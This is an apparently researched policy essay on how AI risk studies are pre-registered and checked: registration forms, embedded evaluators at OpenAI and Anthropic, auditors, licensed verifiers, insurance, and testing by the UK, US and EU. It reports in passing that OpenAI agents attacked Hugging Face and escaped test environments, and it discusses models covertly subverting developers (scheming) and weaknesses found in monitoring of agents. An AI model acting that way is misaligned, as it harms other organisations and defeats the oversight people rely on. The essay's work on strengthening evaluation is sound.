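
The details of what Hong and colleagues registered, and when, matter too:

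- They registered the trial on AsPredicted, a general site for recording study plans, before participants started.
- They registered the full statistical plan after the trial had begun, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.
- They replaced the planned statistical test because too few people had succeeded for it to be valid.
- They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, after the trial but before learning who was in which group. They explained that they had given participants too little material to reach the original figure.

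These changes look reasonable, and Hong and colleagues disclosed them. Without a registration, nobody outside would have known that the threshold had changed. They also divided the work into finer steps than the milestones they had registered. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 steps in their paper, and on 16 of 17 in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The two versions presumably divide the work differently, and a count that depends on how the work is divided is weaker evidence when the division wasn't fixed in advance.

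The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted them on the design but say the funders had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped design and run the trial. The study had industry support, but no single developer commissioned it to justify a release.

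No release depended on the trial, so Hong and colleagues had no danger threshold to register. They note that researchers don't agree on how much help to a novice would be meaningful. The choice of outcome also matters a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, covers biology tasks on a computer and found that novices with AI beat those with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. A developer could honestly register either kind of study and expect a different answer from each.

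### A one-page form

The company in the hospital example could have registered its study on one page before it began. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | People with no security training, working for two weeks, try to break into a practice copy of a hospital network. They have a copy of the model that someone more skilled has retrained to answer everything. |
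| Baseline | A search engine. A third group uses the best open model available on the day of registration, with the same retraining and tools. |
| Measure | The share of each group that gets in, with 100 people in each group. |
| Elicitation budget | Six weeks' work by four engineers and up to $500,000 of computing, using the company's best training methods. |
| Evaluator | One named firm, on a fixed fee, which publishes its own report. The company lists every other firm it asks to run a similar test. |
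| Threshold | A rise of 15 percentage points over the search-engine group. |
| Decision rule | Publish the weights if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below 15 points. If the rise is below 15 but the interval extends past it, delay and test more people. If the rise is 15 or more, keep the weights private. |
| Publication | The form goes on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, on 1 February, before retraining starts. Results follow by 30 April and at least two weeks before any weights, even if the company cancels the release. |
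| Changes | A dated notice, posted before the test it affects. |

In the example, 10 novices succeeded with the search engine and 40 with the fully retrained model, so the company would have to keep the weights private. If it had registered a test of the hosted version, with which 14 succeeded, the interval for the difference would have reached only 13 points and the company could have published the weights. The threshold is therefore useless if the registration specifies the wrong version of the model.

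The decision rule uses the interval because a company could otherwise pass by running a tiny study. Suppose it recruited only 30 people for each group and three in each group got in. The measured rise would be zero, but the interval would extend to just over 15 points, so the company would have to delay. A smaller study makes it easier to pass under the usual practice of reporting "no significant uplift" but harder under this rule, so weak evidence counts against the developer.

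A company that prefers a marginal-risk rule can write one into the form, but it must name the comparison model in advance and limit the total rise in risk across successive releases. If it adds newer rival models to the comparison partway through, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it must publish a dated notice of the change and still report the original comparison.

### When the tests go out of date

A company's form may be obsolete before the study ends, because a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be meaningless for the next. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight-week laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to them. In June 2025, less than 17 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 study had found at most mild help, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its High level in biology.

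This argument is strong against fixing a benchmark score for years, but weaker against fixing one for a single release. METR suggests a workable compromise, in which the developer updates its thresholds regularly and shows the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. Readers can then see whether a threshold changed and judge the reason, without wondering whether a bad score prompted the change. Thresholds that describe what people achieve, such as the share of novices who break into a network, should also last longer than scores on questions that models may soon answer perfectly.

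### What a published threshold gives away

A criminal would learn almost nothing from a published threshold such as 15 percentage points, though some developers may worry that publishing one helps attackers. A detailed account of which steps in an attack are hardest could help an attacker. OpenAI managed this risk in 2024 by publishing its study design, scoring scale and concern level while withholding the tasks and nearly all of the grading criteria.

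Training to the test is a more serious worry. In a risk study, this would mean making the model look weak, for example by removing the exact knowledge the questions test and leaving related knowledge intact. Keeping the threshold secret would not prevent this, because the developer has the motive and already knows the threshold. Secrecy would only hide it from the people who might notice the manipulation. A better precaution is for the evaluator to keep the questions from the developer until the tests are over.

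A developer that still wants secrecy can use a sealed registration. Before the tests, the developer publishes a short fingerprint that a program computes from the document, and afterwards it releases the document itself. If anyone has changed a word, the fingerprint no longer matches. Hong and colleagues used a similar idea for their random allocation. They registered in advance the times at which they would take numbers from a public source of randomness, so nobody could rerun the draw until it gave a result they liked.

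Sealing a form stops a developer from changing the threshold later, but not from withholding the study. The developer could seal five forms with different thresholds and open only the one that suits the result, or never open any. The medical editors refuse registrations that a registry keeps hidden from the public in a "lock box". An AI developer could address part of this concern by publishing each sealed form's title, number and opening date, so that outsiders could count the forms and ask about any that stay sealed.

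The company could also file the full form with a regulator, in confidence if necessary. The regulator could then confirm that the company had applied its thresholds and count the studies that had no published result.

### Registering a weak study

A developer can follow every step and still register a bad question. Prieto and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where registration documents a trial's design but cannot remove a bias already in it. If the form had specified the hosted version of the model, the company would have carried out a misleading study exactly as registered.

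Registering early gives other people time to object while the developer can still change the plan, as METR was able to do with gpt-oss. Public registration would let many more people comment. They would also need enough time, and the developer would need some reason to listen.

Regulators would also need an agreed standard for a good study, which may be harder to achieve. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the best methods for modelling these risks. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to use the "state of the art", which the code does not define, and other rules also leave the choice of methods open. A regulator with a deposited form could therefore detect that a developer had broken its commitments more easily than that its study was poorly designed.

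Pre-registration has barely begun in AI risk testing. There seems to be no public registry dedicated to it, although general archives such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted would do for a first attempt. Filling in the form would take little work compared with running the study. Registration spread in medicine after journal editors refused to consider unregistered trials. AI developers don't need a journal's permission to release a model, so regulators or large customers would have to refuse unregistered studies instead.

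## Evaluators the developer does not control

Registering a plan limits what a developer can do with a study, but the developer still hires whoever carries it out. Several arrangements and proposals from 2026 would loosen that hold. Their supporters describe nearly all of them as "independent", so it helps to ask the same four questions about each:

1. Who appoints the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who can dismiss the evaluator, or decline to have it back?
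4. Who decides what the public can read?

The developer's power to dismiss evaluators is easy to overlook, but it can weaken the evidence even when every evaluator is honest and properly paid. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model that passed one honest test had a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. If the developer can quietly drop an evaluator that flags the model and appoint another, up to three in all, a model that passes has a 10.9% chance of being dangerous, the same as when the developer ran three studies and published one.

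### Outsiders working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

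The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing only the final version of a model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before launch, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo wants outsiders to examine the whole training run, including intermediate versions, the rewards the model received, and what the developer did about warning signs.

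This argument is convincing for dangers that arise inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so testing a finished model before launch could not have prevented the attack. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it plans to assess training runs itself, but the example doesn't rely on Apollo's claims.

The argument is weaker for open weights. If the worry is what strangers will do with a downloaded copy, the right things to test are the final version and whatever a skilled team can turn it into. An embedded evaluator could still help by finding out how many studies the company ran, on which versions, and how hard its staff tried. Without that information, outsiders had to guess whether a published pass was the only one.

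In September 2026 several companies promised to let in outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to an ongoing arrangement with them regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the document was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

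Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps sell Anthropic's products, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the nonprofits with which it is discussing pilots would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, so the question of publication is also open.

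### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions for embedding:

1. AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they are free to say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
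3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may ask only for time-limited redactions, to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, in court or otherwise, and the evaluators' funding would survive such a report.
5. Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

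The rule on other business resembles the American one for accounting firms, and would exclude Accenture.

The signatories say much less about who chooses the evaluators. A company would still pick its own, but if it had to embed several, it would find it harder to drop a critic unnoticed. Some signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run evaluation organisations, so the terms are partly what evaluators want for themselves, though a sceptical reader would also ask for most of them.

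### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR takes no money from AI companies, but when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, OpenAI still controlled much of the access. It let three investigators in for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

They also had far more material than three people could read. They passed much of the analysis to AI agents, which by their own account have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

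The investigation is still useful, because the investigators published its limits and readers can give weight to the findings the investigators checked themselves. But if the investigators didn't report something, that is poor evidence that it didn't happen, because the agents may have missed it and nobody had time to look again. The review also came after the attack, so it could only help prevent later ones.

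On the four questions, METR was independent of OpenAI in who paid it but not in who appointed it. OpenAI never had to dismiss METR, because each visit ended on its own and OpenAI could have declined to arrange another.

### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI turned its promise into agreements two months later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Each has published its terms or had them reported.

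| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may question |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and any extra access |
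| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access; the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any contract. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if a redaction affected its conclusions, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also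 receive the unredacted findings.

The duty to list refusals is valuable because readers usually don't know what an evaluator asked for and didn't get. Here they will be able to count the refusals.

Another clause forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the pilot includes at least one of these. Every model is internal until its developer releases it. If an open-weight developer used the same clause, its evaluator could find a serious danger and the public would not hear about it until people had already downloaded the weights. The board committee would still know, but a hospital or a rival laboratory would not.

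Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has unusual terms for conversations with employees. Apollo may publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that the company had the information and did not disclose it, which is close to the condition that Grossman's theory of disclosure requires.

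Apollo can question only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee without approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to do this a month after OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues in a dispute over contact with outside researchers. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

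Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. Transluce supports him on the pledge, writing that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

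The pilots do worst at protecting the evaluator from dismissal. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not finalised the details. Its staff will therefore write their first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give them next time.

### Checking claims the company has already made

Embedded evaluators could wander through a company's files without reaching any conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a tighter design, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the claims concern scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A developer should be able to say with confidence that:

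1. training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
2. strong tests suggest the model has no tendency to do so;
3. the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally;
4. people would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Stating a claim before the check has some of the benefits of registration, since the company can't later say that it meant something weaker. But the claims are hard to verify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents produce ten million transcripts in a year and 100 of them contain an attempt at subversion. An evaluator who reads 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the 100. So the evaluator has to rely on the company's monitors to pick out suspicious cases, and has to test the monitors too.

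The developer can still decide which claims to make. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

None of Apollo's four claims covers what outsiders could do with published weights. A developer of open models would need to add such a claim, for example that a team with a million dollars could not retrain the model to help novices by more than a registered amount. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss supported roughly that kind of claim, but METR saw only the method and a trial run on another model. An embedded evaluator could have watched the retraining and checked the thresholds OpenAI said it had registered internally.

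### Auditors with professional rules

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further than embedding and call for a profession of auditors with access to confidential information. These auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and who makes its safety decisions.

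They grade audits by how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusions:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and mostly concerns particular systems.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

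Even the best audit a company can advertise today cannot rule out that the company lied to the auditors about something important.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships, and would make people wait before moving between industry and auditing. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. Some evaluators already have a rule about equity. Apollo Research, for example, takes anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

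Few people in the field have no ties to the industry, so waiting periods would exclude many potential evaluators. One compromise is to bar people only from auditing their former employer. But a former OpenAI engineer could then audit Anthropic while still holding OpenAI shares, so the rule on shares would also have to cover the audited company's competitors.

Brundage and colleagues say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration, but they don't settle who should pay. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the threat of losing accreditation may not be enough, because auditors there filed false reports even though they risked losing their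 licences. A body that repeated a random sample of audits without warning would probably deter false reports better, though repeating an assessment of a whole AI company would cost far more than repeating a chimney reading.

### Licensed verifiers

American legislators have mostly adopted a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI developers or systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills, three of which matter most here.

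| Measure | Status | Who must undergo a check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Passed in September 2026 | Nobody | When a company chooses to |
| SB 315, Illinois | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, federal | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Every six months |

Under SB 813, organisations can be designated as verifiers by a state agency if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. But developers do not have to hire any of them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of SB 813 that would have protected compliant developers from lawsuits over harm, and reports that this version failed. Kalkar and colleagues list the bill among the enacted laws and do not mention any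 such protection.

Illinois requires each company to publish a safety framework and "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law. An auditor can find that a company followed its framework even if the framework sets a very generous threshold. In the hospital example, a company that wrote "substantial help means more than half of novices getting in" before the study could release a model that got 40 of them in and still pass its audit.

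The federal bill would have the Department of Commerce license verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. This partly answers the question about publication, because a developer could not hide a bad finding entirely. AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

Letting developers choose their verifier can make a pass much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous and a government licenses five verifiers. Four of them catch 80% of dangerous models and the fifth catches 30%, and all five wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If developers can tell which is which, they will all go to the fifth. A model that passes then has a 16.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5.3% if it had passed one of the other four.

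A licensing body could revoke the lenient firm's license if it noticed the leniency, and publishing every verifier's pass rate would help. But a high pass rate could also mean that the firm's clients had safer models, so the body would need to re-test some of them. Supporters of IVOs also expect competition to improve technical standards. It can do so if the developers hiring verifiers want strict checks. A developer selling to banks might, but one that gives its weights away has fewer customers of that kind.

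Kalkar and colleagues worry about capture, in which the industry comes to control the people who are supposed to check it. They point out that developers hold the information an evaluation needs, and that governing bodies for the field barely exist. They also fear ideological capture, so they would let lawmakers decide which risks need checking, and verifiers would only apply the lawmakers' criteria.

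Their design fits open weights badly. They want each finding to apply only to a defined version, use and operating environment, and to lapse when someone changes the system. That is sensible for a hospital's scheduling software, but people will alter a downloaded model in thousands of ways that no verifier reviews. A finding about the original version, used as intended, would cover very few of these altered versions. For open weights, the verifier would have to test the worst version that a capable outsider could make, and state in the finding that it did so.

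### Paying evaluators without choosing them

A levy would address the problem of selection more directly. Every large developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or the computing power it uses for training, and a separate body would assign evaluators and pay them from the fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund along these lines, and Kalkar and colleagues want to separate payers from evaluators without burdening taxpayers.

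With the same five verifiers, random assignment would send one model in five to the lenient firm. A model that passed would have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, less than half the figure when developers choose their verifier. The chance would be higher than 5.3% because the lenient firm would still evaluate some models. But random assignment removes that firm's reward for being lenient, so it might improve, as many of the Gujarat auditors did when factories could no longer choose them.

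The supply of experts is a bigger problem for AI than it was for pollution. The Frontier Model Forum calls the ecosystem of third-party evaluators "relatively nascent", and those evaluators have different specialties. SecureBio knows biology and METR knows AI agents, so random assignment could give either one a job suited to the other. The body could choose by expertise instead and keep the benefit, which comes from taking the choice away from the developer. But if only one organisation can test for a particular danger, it will get every assignment, and no competitor will be able to show that its work is poor.

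Developers can also object to showing their most valuable secrets to an evaluator they did not choose. The fund could give them a limited right to reject an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security problem or a tie to a rival. If the fund published the number of rejections, a company that rejected four evaluators in a row would attract attention.

A fund can be captured too. A few companies would supply most of its money and could threaten to lobby against the levy, and its officials might hope for jobs at those companies. Setting the levy by law for several years would weaken the lobbying threat. The fund might also come to favour evaluators who find danger, because alarming results would justify its budget. Publishing full methods and letting the company reply in the same report would help readers notice this bias.

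### Making insurers carry the risk

An AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing licensed verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk loses its own money when claims arrive, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but insurance has an advantage over auditing because a lenient auditor collects its fee even if the model causes harm.

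When a developer buys insurance, it picks the insurer and pays the premium, but the insurer decides whether to send in evaluators and what they should look for. A developer that disliked their findings could move to another insurer at renewal. The findings would probably stay between the developer and the insurer, and the public would learn only that the developer was insured.

Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has caused almost no catastrophic losses so far. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve requests from insurers about excluding AI risks, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them. Even so, insurers have sometimes covered new risks with little data. American insurers began covering nuclear power stations in the 1950s with very little experience of accidents, by pooling their capital, although Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability.

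A cap on payouts would weaken an insurer's reason to study catastrophic risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but if the policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. A $1 million study that led the developer to halve the risk would save society $5 million on average but the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. Compulsory insurance would therefore give insurers a good reason to look for moderate, frequent harms but a weak one to look for catastrophes, which are the main concern of most commissioned risk studies.

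If a model's weights are open, the insurer also pays nothing for an attack that nobody can trace to the model. Insurance would work best for a company's hosted products and for accidents on its own premises. If models escape from test environments and attack other firms, as OpenAI's did, it is at least possible to identify whom to sue.

### Which checks come before the weights

Nearly all of these arrangements follow a calendar instead of a company's releases. OpenAI published all four sizes of GPT-2 within nine months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 14 days after announcing the model. Either sequence could fall entirely between two annual audits. If a company publishes weights at a random point in the year, the next annual audit comes six months later on average. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, they would have downloaded the weights about 18 million times by then.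 Assessments every six months would cut the average delay to three months and the downloads to about nine million, but three months is still far too late to recall the weights.

A calendar audit can still influence a release that comes before it. If a company promises in its framework to test for a particular danger before releasing a model, its staff know that an auditor will later ask for the test. This deters the company from breaking its promises if the penalty is large enough. It helps only if the promises are useful, and it does nothing about dangers the framework leaves out.

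Embedded evaluators could be there at the right time if their arrangement is continuous. Anthropic has committed to a continuous arrangement, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends one, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. But being present only lets evaluators object. None of the November terms that OpenAI's assessors have described lets them delay a release, and Transluce's terms forbid it from publishing anything about a model that is still internal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that serious concerns go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company doesn't deal with them.

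Brundage and colleagues propose that new releases trigger a fresh review, but their scheme is voluntary. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, though each company finds its own evaluators. Compulsory insurance would hold up a release only if the law banned publishing weights without it, in which case an insurer could block the release by refusing cover.

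A legislature could bar large developers from publishing a model's weights until a set number of days after an evaluator they did not choose has delivered a report. None of the American measures that Kalkar and colleagues list includes such a rule. It would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and foreign competitors would not have to wait. The legislature could limit these drawbacks by exempting models clearly weaker than those already available for download, but someone other than the developer would have to decide which models qualify.

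## Testing by governments

A government can appoint its own evaluators and pay them out of taxes, so the developer can't choose them or cut off their pay. But the evaluators need access to the model, which only the developer has before release. In Britain and the United States, they get access by agreement with the developer. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, has had a legal right to demand access since 2 August 2026.

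The two relevant American agencies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service.

| | Britain: AI Security Institute | United States: CAISI and the NSA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | The Commission can demand it |
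| Is testing voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Not for the developer |
| Who chooses the tests | The institute | The government, partly in secret | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| What the public sees | What the institute decides to publish | Occasional reports | The Commission has no duty to publish results |
| Can it delay a release? | No | Not through testing | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to launch |

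### Britain tests by invitation

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 and runs it as part of a ministry. Its staff choose which dangers to test for. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four areas: misuse (mainly involving chemistry, biology or hacking), effects on society, AI systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards.

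The institute described a pilot scheme for testing models in tiers. Staff begin with automated tests that take a few days. If the results look worrying, they spend a week or two on manual work, and for the largest jumps in ability they may spend several weeks on expert attacks and trials with volunteers. This saves scarce staff time, but whether a model gets the more thorough tests depends on the results of the least thorough ones.

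Suppose, with invented figures, that the quick tests flag 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and that the full tests, given only to flagged models, then flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Of the earlier 1,000 models, 92 of the 200 dangerous ones would get through, 80 of them without being given the full tests. A model that passed would have a 10.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% if every model had been given the full tests. The institute listed the risk of such misses as an open question. It also thought the science too young for any evaluator to certify a model as safe.

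The institute can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation would change this. Even goodwill may not be enough. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official explained that "they're American companies".

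Anthropic had already left the institute out when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration dropped its request after 17 days. Z.ai waited 14 days before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, so a 17-day interruption could cover the whole period in which a government might test an open-weight model.

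### American agreements and a secret benchmark

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the newer agreements provide for evaluations before deployment. Neither announcement named Meta, a major publisher of open weights.

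CAISI tests the models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Although a developer cannot dismiss CAISI, a new administration can change what it looks for. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

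In June 2026 President Trump created a separate process for models that are good at hacking. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. Developers can then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft had included a mandatory 90-day review. The signed version is voluntary and disclaims any power to require a licence for publishing a model. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model whose main danger was biological.

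Very little about the process is public. When the administration finalised the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately say what measures it would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). CBS News later reported that the White House had still not released the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

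The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as third-party assessors.

As with a developer's own tests, the case for keeping the questions secret is stronger than the case for keeping the threshold secret. If the NSA decides that a model is not covered, outsiders can't tell whether it was far below the threshold or just under it. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss.

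### Europe can demand access

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can ask for documents and, if those don't show whether the company is complying, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through an API or more directly, including to its source code.

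If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the British institute nor CAISI has comparable powers. Still, a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine could make a developer more careful before release, at least if it has substantial business in Europe.

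The code of practice deals more directly with testing before release. Companies can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that meets the code's conditions.
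- The company looked for a qualified evaluator early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This commitment has no separate exemption for open-weight models. The Act spares free and open-source models some paperwork, but not if they pose a systemic risk. The code also requires companies to give outside evaluators access after launch, which they can do by publishing the weights. That is reasonable for monitoring, but evaluations done after the weights are published can't inform the decision to publish them.

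Both exceptions leave the developer some room. If a company judges each model against its predecessor, it may skip outside testing for several releases in a row, even if the total increase in risk is large. A company that offers too little time or money may also truthfully report that no qualified evaluator came forward. The shortage of evaluators makes that exception understandable, but regulators should ask what terms the company offered. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that they do.

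### A test that took five months to build

In December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes it as a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the test without human help.

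GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing on Britain's most advanced cyber test, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The institute had expected to use the test for months, and it also saw the models carry out original security research for the first time.

The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that usually stop them from helping with attacks. The result is therefore good evidence of the models' ability, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the product or how a well-defended company would fare. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

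The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model completes the whole test, the result can't show how much more it could have done on a harder one. OpenAI's gpt-oss study had the opposite problem, because every model failed the simulated attacks.

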